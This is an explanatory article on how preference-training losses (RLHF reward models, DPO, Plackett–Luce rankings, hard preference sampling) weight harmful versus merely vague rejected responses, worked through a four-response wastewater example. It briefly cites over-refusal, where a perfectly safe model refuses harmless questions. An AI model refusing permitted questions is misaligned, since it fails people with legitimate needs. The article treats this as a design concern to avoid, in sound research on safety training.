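# How preference optimisation treats rejected responses, and what this means for safety

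## How preference training uses rejected responses

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. People or automated graders rank several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable relative to those like the rejected ones. Developers apply these methods after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, to make it follow instructions and to discourage dangerous or offensive output.

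The preferred response is the one that raters ranked first for a prompt, and any response ranked below it is a rejected response (papers also write "dispreferred"). Some rejected responses are harmful, meaning that they break a safety rule, while others are merely less helpful, meaning that they are safe but another answer was more useful. Whether training can treat the two differently depends on what the raters recorded and how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, uses it.

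### From demonstrations to rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the training sequence that most later work follows. It introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 prompts. This stage involves no rejected responses, since the model sees only answers it should imitate.

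Rejected responses entered at the next stage, when labellers ranked four to nine of the fine-tuned model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Such comparisons are often cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations, because a person who could not write the best answer can still recognise the better of two.

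There are two ways to train a language model on ranked responses. One trains a separate model to score responses and then applies reinforcement learning. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the ranked responses. Both make the same assumption about how rankings arise.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a factory manager asks a chatbot how to pay less for treating the plant's wastewater, and the model produces four responses.

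| Response | Content | Character | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explains how to reuse rinse water and cut the volume that needs treatment | Safe and useful | 3 |
| B | Suggests "looking into efficiency" and asking a professional | Safe but vague | 2 |
| C | Suggests inventing an excuse to put off a routine inspection | Mildly harmful | 1 |
| D | Explains how to release toxic waste unnoticed above a town's water intake | Seriously harmful | 0 |

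A careful rater might give these scores when putting everything on one scale, and the ranking is A, B, C, D. B, C and D are all rejected responses, but only C and D are harmful, while B is just less helpful than A.

### Turning a ranking into a probability

Raters disagree with one another, and the same rater may waver, so the standard methods treat a ranking as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another:

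$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores in the table are the rewards, a rater prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and A to D with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 0.95.

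The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking. It imagines the rater choosing the best response from the whole set, putting it aside, choosing the best of what remains, and so on down the list. For $K$ responses the probability of a ranking $\tau$ is a product of these choices:

$$P(\tau \mid y_1,\dots,y_K,x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{\tau(j)})}}$$

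Here $y_{\tau(k)}$ is the response in place $k$. Each numerator is the term for the response chosen at that step, and each denominator is the sum of the terms for all responses still available. For the ranking A, B, C, D, the first three choices have probabilities of about 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, and the last is certain, so the ranking has a probability of about 0.31. With only two responses, the product reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

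Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to all four scores leaves every probability unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. The reward scale therefore has no natural zero, and so no level below which a response counts as unsafe.

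### The route through a reward model

In the older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its loss comes straight from Bradley–Terry:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the preferred (winning) response in a pair, and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one. $\phi$ represents the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, which is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The loss falls as the margin grows. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs in each ranking, so a pair such as C and D,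 both ranked below A, also contributes.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from the start of this training, usually just after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward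 model overrates. This stage does not use the rejected responses directly. The raters' judgement of D affects it only through the scores that the reward model gives to similar new text.

### The direct route

DPO removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement learning objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

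The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies up the responses with high reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

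The awkward last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains for the model in training is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is positive for a response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative for one that has become less probable. When training begins with an exact copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is zero. Putting this quantity in place of the reward model's score gives the DPO loss for a single pair:

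$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs in the dataset. Each $\hat r_\theta$ is the scaled log-ratio defined above, so the loss contains the model's own probabilities for both the winning and the losing response.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model inside the loss takes the place of a separate KL penalty. The value of $\beta$ determines how large a change in odds a given reward margin represents. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, and at that setting a reward margin of 1 means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Small changes in token probabilities can produce a shift this large because they multiply across the whole response.

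Making the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce product gives a version of DPO for full rankings. In both versions, the loss includes the probability of the rejected response, so DPO acts directly on the text that raters turned down, not only on a score learned from it. That text need not come from the model being trained. Developers often reuse public comparison datasets, whose labels limit what a model can learn with any loss.

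### What two widely used datasets contain

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues built at Anthropic from conversations between crowdworkers and language models (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper, describes each record as a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the worker judged more helpful or more harmless, depending on the task.

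What counts as a rejected response in HH-RLHF depends on the task, though later users often treat the dataset as one overall ranking. In the helpfulness part, workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, which is then treated as the rejected one. The first collection held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 more for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

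The two kinds of label measure different things. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one part of the data did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on the mixture learned both. A red-teaming label also does not show whether either response was unacceptable. The pair could be C and D, or two polite refusals, one slightly less careful than the other. Workers could indicate how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences, then gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

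Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 265,000 question–answer pairs for *PKU-SafeRLHF* from 44,600 prompts, most of which were written by language models to draw out harmful answers. Annotators judged each answer individually before comparing it with another. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk under any of 19 harm categories, which include cybercrime, privacy violation, environmental damage and animal abuse. A harmless answer to a dangerous question counts as safe.

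Unsafe answers also receive one of three levels of severity, a graded judgement of how bad the harm is:

- Minor harm stays within the law and needs no outside help to put right.
- Moderate harm calls for a public authority or a professional, and can include the death of an individual.
- Severe harm strikes groups of people and needs national or international resources for recovery.

So the scale depends largely on how many people an answer could harm. An answer that helps to kill one person may rank as moderate, while D, which threatens a town's water, ranks nearer the top.

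In addition to these labels, the dataset contains 166,800 preference records that compare answers. For most purposes, the important ones are the double judgements, in which annotators state separately which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. These judgements can favour different answers. In one sample record, a user wants to break into a government database. Both answers are unsafe and labelled severe, but annotators marked the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful. The dataset also contains single preferences, in which annotators made one overall judgement, so researchers can compare the two methods.

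These richer labels are still human judgements, made with considerable machine assistance. Ji and colleagues report agreement of between 82 and 88 per cent among crowdworkers, quality checkers, researchers and the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 had already suggested labels to the annotators, so its agreement with them is not fully independent. Researchers still use the data. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train on a smaller release of about 27,000 entries, each with the more helpful answer marked and both answers labelled safe or unsafe.

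### What disappears when only the ranking remains

A record of only the order of the four responses shows that B came second and D came last, but not that B was harmless or where the safety boundary lies between B and D. Under the scores in the table, Bradley–Terry gives the same probability, 0.73, for A over B, B over C and C over D, even though the middle comparison is between a safe response and a harmful one.

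Reward model scores also don't measure how harmful a rejected response is. A single ranking gives the order of the responses but not the distance between them, so training has to estimate that distance from how consistently raters choose one kind of response over another. A large margin therefore means that raters would nearly always agree. Raters may almost all prefer a clear answer to a garbled one, yet split over two answers when one contains a subtle but dangerous instruction.

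Sometimes the ranking itself works against safety. Suppose raters reward usefulness and find C more useful than B because it at least offers the manager something to do. The ranking becomes A, C, B, D, with scores of 3 for A, 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for D, so the harmful C is now preferred to the safe B. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar rule. When criteria conflicted during training, their labellers put helpfulness to the user first, and the team asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The problem is worse for openly dangerous requests because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, the most helpful answer is often the most unsafe.

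Besides ranking outputs, InstructGPT's labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged outputs that gave harmful advice or encouraged violence. These ratings and flags were for evaluation, and the reward model's loss does not include them. The team had earlier asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

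A blanket rule that safe responses must always win would be simpler, but it would risk over-refusal. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* that a perfectly safe model may refuse even harmless questions. Such a model could fail a factory manager with a legitimate question about a water bill. Raters therefore have good reason to mark B down for vagueness, and B needs to lose to A without the model learning that B was dangerous.

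*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual losses don't distinguish rejected responses that are dangerous from those that are only less useful. It adds that a loss over the full ranking even trains the model to favour a harmful response over a worse one. As a remedy, the paper proposes hard preference sampling, which puts more weight on rejected responses that score close to the preferred one.

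## Do the standard losses treat all rejected responses alike?

Besides objecting that a full-ranking loss favours a harmful response over a worse one, Zou and colleagues argue that the Plackett–Luce loss treats all rejected responses equally, because each one enters the denominator in the same way. They also object that the pairwise loss covers only the two responses in the pair, so a harmful answer can go uncorrected because nobody selected it for comparison.

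These claims are about formulas, so we can check them with a little calculus on the factory manager's four responses. Equal treatment fairly describes one term of the Plackett–Luce loss, and only at the start of training. The full loss separates the rejected responses sharply by rank, which can differ from how harmful the responses are.

### Measuring the push on each response

The derivative of a loss with respect to one response's reward measures how the loss changes when that reward rises slightly. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the reward up when the derivative is negative and down when it is positive, with a strength equal to the derivative's size.

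In DPO these pushes act on the model's own probabilities. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, work out the link for a method that trains models on tasks with several automatic checks per answer. For a loss $\ell$ it is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \beta\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r_i}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

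where $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more probable. The derivative is therefore the weight that each response carries in the update, and a response with a derivative of zero contributes nothing. All the responses share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one also shifts the others, and a push on a reward does not guarantee that the response's probability moves the same way.

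The calculations start from equal rewards because DPO starts with every implicit reward at zero, however probable each response is. The starting model could be a million times more likely to produce B than D, and both would still have an implicit reward of zero.

### Choosing the winner

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the Plackett–Luce loss is a sum of three terms, one for each choice that the imagined rater makes:

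$$\ell_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\log P(\text{A from A, B, C, D}) - \log P(\text{B from B, C, D}) - \log P(\text{C from C, D})$$

*C2-DPO* (2025) writes each term as an ordinary classification problem. The label is one for the response that should win that choice and zero for everything else still in the running. Differentiating a term of this kind gives the model's current probability for a response minus its label. For the choice of A from all four, which will be called the first-choice term, this is

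$$\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial \hat r_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=\mathrm{A}], \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=\mathrm{A}]$ is one for A and zero for the rest. With equal rewards each $p_i$ is 0.25, so A gets −0.75 and B, C and D get +0.25 each. The first-choice term pushes the vague but safe answer down exactly as hard as the instructions for releasing toxic waste. This is the equal treatment that Zou and colleagues see in the denominator.

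Some methods use the first-choice term alone as their loss. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, ranks the top response above the others but leaves the others unordered. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does the same for language models that recommend products, where each example pairs the title a user chose with several titles drawn at random. Nobody has ranked the random titles against each other, so the loss discards no ranking information. It would discard some if applied to the factory manager's responses, which a rater has ranked in full.

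The equal push does not last beyond the start of training. Chen and colleagues show that the push on each rejected response is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial \hat r_i} = (1-p_{\mathrm{A}})\times\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j\neq \mathrm{A}} e^{\hat r_j}} \qquad (i \neq \mathrm{A})$$

The factor $1-p_{\mathrm{A}}$ is common to all the rejected responses and shrinks as the model learns to pick A. The fraction divides the push among them, with the largest share going to the response with the highest implicit reward. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the loss concentrates on the rejected responses that the model separates least well from the winner. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weighting for models that compare one correct image with several wrong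 ones. The claim of equal treatment is therefore too strong even for the first-choice term. The formula weights the rejected responses unequally once their implicit rewards differ, although it adds no outside judgement of them.

For safety, that weighting may push hardest against the wrong response. Suppose training has brought the implicit rewards to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the scores that the careful rater gave. The derivatives are then −0.36 for A, +0.24 for B, +0.09 for C and +0.03 for D, so the safe answer B gets more than seven times the push of the dangerous answer D. This makes sense if the only aim is to find the best answer, since B is the closest rival to A and D is already far behind. If the model had raised D's reward instead, D would get the largest push. The weights depend on the model's current rewards, not on how dangerous the text is. And because implicit rewards measure change from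 the reference model, a dangerous answer that was already likely before training gets no extra push for that.

The common factor also weakens the push on each rejected response as the list grows. With four responses, each rejected response starts with a push of 0.25. With 100 responses, it starts with 0.01, because the 99 rejected responses share a total of 0.99. A single dangerous response among many dull ones therefore starts with a very small push.

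### The full ranking

Adding the other two choices changes the picture. At equal rewards, the derivatives are:

| Choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from all four | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B from B, C and D | 0 | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| C from C and D | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Full ranking | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |

B loses one choice and wins the next, and the win has the larger effect, so the full Plackett–Luce loss pushes B up. C loses twice before it wins and is pushed down slightly. D loses all three times and is pushed down thirteen times as strongly as C. The full loss therefore does not treat rejected responses alike. Zou and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the loss "explores relative preferences among dispreferred responses". Their description of the denominator is accurate for each term alone, but not for the sum of the terms.

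Yamashita and colleagues give a general rule for the direction of the push. For every response except the last, it depends on the sum of the model's probabilities of picking that response at each choice in which it took part, including the one it won. Training pushes the response up if the sum is below one and down if it is above one. The last response never wins a choice, so training always pushes it down. For C, the probabilities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50 add up to 1.08, so C goes down by 0.08.

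In a long ranking this rule has a surprising result. With $K$ responses and equal rewards, the total for the response in place $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{K-k+1}$$

which stays below one for roughly the first 63 per cent of the list. Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt for their experiments and ranked them with a reward model. On a ranking of that length, the full loss starts by pushing up the top 63 responses, 62 of which are rejected ones. The runner-up gets a push of 0.98, hardly weaker than the winner's 0.99.

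After training on HH-RLHF, they measured how far the preferred response had gained on the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The average was 0.35 with the pairwise loss but −0.80 with the full Plackett–Luce loss, so under the full loss the rejected responses had, on average, gained on the preferred ones. This may be partly because the full loss pushes up the runner-up almost as hard as the winner. The evidence is suggestive at best, since both losses ended with negative averages on PKU-SafeRLHF (−5.4 for pairs and −6.9 for full rankings), and this margin does not measure how many outputs are harmful.

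### Separating by rank and separating by harm

In the ranking A, B, C, D, the order of preference is also the order of safety, so a loss that separates by rank appears to separate by harm. The two come apart in the variant ranking A, C, B, D, where raters put usefulness first, and the derivatives follow the places:

| Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |
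| A, C, B, D | −0.75 | +0.08 | −0.42 | +1.08 |

The full loss now pushes the mildly harmful response up and the safe one down. This is mathematically correct, because the raters preferred C and the loss follows their ranking. But a developer who reads "rejected" as "unsafe" would not expect training to make a harmful rejected response more likely.

Even when the raters' order matches the order of harm, the push on a response depends on what else is in the list. Suppose the model also produces a response E that is worse than D, and the ranking becomes A, B, C, D, E. C is still third, but its derivative changes from +0.08 to −0.22, and training now pushes it up because it ranks above two responses instead of one. This matters for dangerous prompts, where a developer who samples many answers may collect mostly harmful ones. The full loss would then begin by raising the less harmful ones, which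 is what Zou and colleagues object to.

Their objection needs some qualification, though, because a ranking concerns relative rewards. Yamashita and colleagues prove that the derivatives always sum to zero, so the loss cannot push D's reward down without pushing another reward up. The loss requires C to have a higher implicit reward than D, which is possible even if C becomes extremely unlikely.

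The pushes also change during training. If raters' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average push on every response falls to zero once the model's implicit rewards have the same gaps. At DPO's usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of producing C instead of A would then be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times lower than in the reference model. Training would have raised the odds of C relative to D, but the model would very rarely produce either. Real training runs may stop far short of this point, so the early pushes still matter.

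For the variant ranking, a perfect fit raises the odds of C against B relative to the reference model, so the same reasoning is not reassuring. When raters have placed a harmful response above a safe one, longer training only fits the model more closely to that preference.

### What a pair leaves out

The pairwise loss is the simplest of the three to differentiate. When A is compared with D at equal rewards, the gradient is −0.5 for A, +0.5 for D, and zero for B and C. Zou and colleagues describe taking the most and least preferred responses from a longer ranking, and their claim is exactly right in that case. C is harmful, but it does not appear in the loss. Training against D may still make the model less likely to produce C, since the effect can carry over to similar text, but this depends on the model, not the loss.

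The omission comes from the choice of pairs, not from the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging the loss over every pair in the ranking, as Ouyang and colleagues did, gives gradients of −0.25 for A, −0.08 for B, +0.08 for C and +0.25 for D. Every response now has a nonzero gradient with the same sign as under the full Plackett–Luce loss, but the gradients are evenly spaced, so the last response no longer stands out. C goes down only because it loses two of its three comparisons, so this loss also separates responses by rank.

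Developers have a practical reason to keep to one pair, because a loss over the whole ranking requires running every response through the model and computing an update from all of them. Zou and colleagues report that fine-tuning took about 168 hours of GPU time with the full Plackett–Luce loss and 63 hours with pairs. Using all the pairs in a ranking would lose much of the time saved, because every response would again have to go through the model.

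How much a single pair leaves out also depends on the dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF supply responses in pairs, so a pairwise loss on the original data covers them all. Some responses are left out when developers generate more for the same prompt, as Zou and colleagues did, and then use only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

### Where the complaints conflict

Answering the complaint about equal treatment requires a loss that distinguishes between rejected responses. Ranking harmful responses, the subject of the other complaint, is one way to do that. If a developer removes the last two terms from the full Plackett–Luce loss, it no longer trains the model to favour C over D, but the remaining first-choice term starts with an equal push of +0.25 on each rejected response. Putting the terms back separates the rejected responses but also trains the model to favour C over D again.

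Zou and colleagues run into this conflict in their own derivation. They first drop the later terms, so that the model learns to reject everything except the winner, and then criticise the resulting loss for treating all rejected responses equally. They resolve the conflict by keeping every rejected response on the losing side but giving more weight to near-misses. The two complaints are compatible if unequal treatment means pushing some responses down harder than others without ever counting a harmful response as the winner of a comparison.

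Another option is to stop ranking once only harmful answers remain. Suppose B is marked safe and both C and D harmful. Keeping the choices of A and B but dropping the choice between C and D gives −0.75 for A, −0.42 for B, and +0.58 each for C and D. B goes up, C and D go down, and neither harmful answer gains from being better than the other.

The method of Yamashita and colleagues can handle incomplete rankings like this one by adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. They designed it for a different purpose, and their main examples are programs that pass different sets of tests, where calling one program better than another would often be arbitrary. Using the method for safety would require a label showing where the harmful responses begin, which a plain ranking does not contain. It would also lose the distinction between C and D, which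 matters if some harmful answers are far worse than others.

### Why "lost" is the same signal for a vague answer and a dangerous one

Most preference data consists of pairs, and the pairwise loss doesn't take into account why a rater rejected a response. Suppose A beats B in one pair and D in another. If the two responses in each pair have equal rewards, the gradient of the loss in both pairs is −0.5 with respect to the winner's reward and +0.5 with respect to the loser's. These values would be the same whether the rater rejected D for poor spelling or because following it would poison a town.

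The two pairs do drift apart as training goes on, but harm is not the cause. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_l-\hat r_w\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives them. The only factor that varies in strength from pair to pair is $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong order. This factor is useful, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it could make the language model's output degenerate. But it measures how badly the model orders the pair, which is different from how bad the losing answer is. With implicit rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the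 factor is 0.27 for A against B and 0.05 for A against D. Once the model has learned to rank the dangerous answer far below A, most of the remaining push goes to the vague one.

The pairwise loss has different effects on different rejected texts, making vague advice less likely in one case and instructions for dumping waste less likely in the other. If dangerous instructions also lose more consistently than vague answers, the model will learn a larger gap for them. This explains why ordinary preference training can reduce harmful output at all. But the larger gap depends on raters seeing similar cases often enough for the pattern to show, and agreeing about them. A rare kind of dangerous answer may appear in only a few pairs, each with the same weight as a pair decided by style.

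Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) address the same weakness in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They note that a preferred response is sometimes only slightly better than the other, while annotators will have a much stronger preference when one response is harmful or toxic, yet standard DPO uses only which response won. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also concludes that the DPO objective cannot reflect how strongly raters prefer one response. Amini and colleagues propose requiring a larger gap between the two responses when the preference is stronger. That would separate D from B if raters felt more strongly about D, but raters can also feel strongly about an answer that is harmless and useless, such as a page of gibberish.

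## Hard preference sampling: more weight on near-misses

DPO and the full-ranking loss weight rejected responses by their place in the ranking and by the model's own implicit rewards. Hard preference sampling, which Zou and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, also uses a separate reward model to score every rejected response. Training then gives more weight to near-misses, the rejected responses that score closest to the preferred one. The method still treats every rejected response as worse than the preferred one, but it has no label for harm, and the near-miss among the factory manager's four responses is B, the harmless one.

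### Where the idea comes from

The case for near-misses comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together in an internal space and different items far apart. Each training step compares an item, called the anchor, with a similar one and with several different ones, called negatives. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network learns better from hard negatives, which are difficult to tell apart from the anchor. For example, a photograph of a lynx is more useful for learning what a cat looks like than a photograph of a bus. The paper's sampling methods let the developer set how hard the negatives are, and they improved performance on several kinds of data. At the extreme setting, each class forms a tight cluster and the classes lie as far apart as possible.

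Zou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to responses. They argue that a model that can distinguish A from the closest rejected response will also reject weaker responses more easily. Contrastive methods usually measure closeness by comparing internal representations, but Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to get good representations of whole generated responses, so they use closeness in reward.

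This weakens the analogy. Two photographs that lie close together in a good representation have a lot in common, but two responses can have almost equal scores and nothing else in common. Learning to prefer A's specific advice to B's vague advice teaches the model to be specific, but it is unclear why that should make it less willing to explain how to dump toxic waste.

The argument works better when the harmful response also scores well. Suppose another answer explains water reuse as clearly as A but adds a step that breaks the discharge rules. A reward model might score it just below A, and training on near-misses would then focus on the one difference that matters for safety.

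A near-miss can also be a good answer that was ranked too low. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) points out that negatives picked from the anchor's neighbours can belong to the same class as the anchor. Similarly, among 100 answers from one model, the answer ranked second may be as good as the one ranked first, or better if a noisy reward model put them in the wrong order. Training would then push hard against a good answer.

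Zou and colleagues accept this risk because nobody can guarantee that the lower-ranked responses are free of harmful content. For prompts with several good answers, they suggest adding a second loss term that treats the second-ranked response as the winner and rejects only the responses below it. Someone would first have to decide which answers are good enough, because a ranking alone doesn't contain that information.

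### From the first-choice loss to a single draw

The method starts from the first-choice term, which trains the model to pick A from the whole list. With $N$ rejected responses, it is

$$\ell_1 = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}}}{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}} + N\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\neq \mathrm A} e^{\hat r_i}}$$

The two $N$s cancel, but writing them out shows that the rejected responses enter the loss through a plain average. Hard preference sampling replaces that average with a weighted one. If $s_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, its weight is

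$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_{j\neq \mathrm A} e^{\gamma s_j}}$$

and the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{HPS}} = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}}}{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}} + N\sum_{i\neq \mathrm A} q_i\, e^{\hat r_i}}$$

The number $\gamma$ controls the weighting. When $\gamma$ is zero, every rejected response has the same weight and the loss reduces to the first-choice term. A positive $\gamma$ gives more weight to high-scoring rejected responses, and a negative one gives more weight to low-scoring ones. The push on each rejected response is proportional to $q_i e^{\hat r_i}$, the product of the reward model's weight $q_i$ and the implicit-reward weight $e^{\hat r_i}$ that Chen and colleagues found in the first-choice term. At the start of DPO training, every $\hat r_i$ is zero, so the weights $q_i$ alone determine how the push is divided among the responses.

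Computing this loss would still mean running every response through the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore draw one rejected response $y$ per prompt, choosing response $i$ with probability $q_i$, and use it in place of the weighted average. The loss for that draw simplifies to

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}}}{e^{\hat r_{\mathrm A}} + N e^{\hat r_y}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\mathrm A} - \hat r_y - \log N\big)$$

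This is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair A and $y$, except for the constant $\log N$, so in practice hard preference sampling is mainly a rule for choosing the losing response in each pair.

The constant may also matter. It works like the offset that Amini and colleagues proposed, but it is the same for every pair and depends only on the length of the list. With 99 rejected responses it is about 4.6, and the initial push on each side of the pair is 0.99 instead of 0.5. The $N$ appears in the version of the loss that Zou and colleagues use in their proofs, but it cancels for a uniform list in another version in their appendix. If their training code keeps the $N$, the constant could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses regardless of how the method chose the rejected response.

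### Which response gets the attention

With scores of 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, the probabilities of drawing each one are:

| γ | B (safe but vague) | C (mildly harmful) | D (seriously harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At $\gamma = 1$, training compares A with the harmless answer B two times in three, and with D, the instructions for releasing toxic waste, one time in eleven. At $\gamma = 5$, it would draw D about once in 22,000 times. The rule samples the vague answer more often than the dangerous one whenever $\gamma$ is positive, and less often only when $\gamma$ is negative.

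A better reward model makes this worse. Zou and colleagues chose theirs from the ten that did best on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Such a model should give openly dangerous text a very low score, and with a positive $\gamma$, training almost never uses responses that score very low. The method gives a harmful response more weight only if the reward model fails to penalise it or if the response is useful enough to offset the penalty.

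Zou and colleagues call for a $\gamma$ above 1 when they introduce the method, but in their experiments they raise it from −5 to 5 during training, so the runs begin with the rule reversed. Early on, training nearly always compares A with D. Their pairwise baseline does nearly the same throughout, because it uses the best and worst responses in the list. Halfway through, each rejected response is equally likely to be compared with A, and by the end A is almost always compared with B.

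If $\gamma$ rises at a steady rate, B and D each account for about 44 per cent of the draws over the whole run and C for 12 per cent. The dangerous answer is therefore drawn often, but in the half of the schedule that contradicts the argument for near-misses. The mildly harmful answer is drawn least because it is neither the best nor the worst of the rejected responses.

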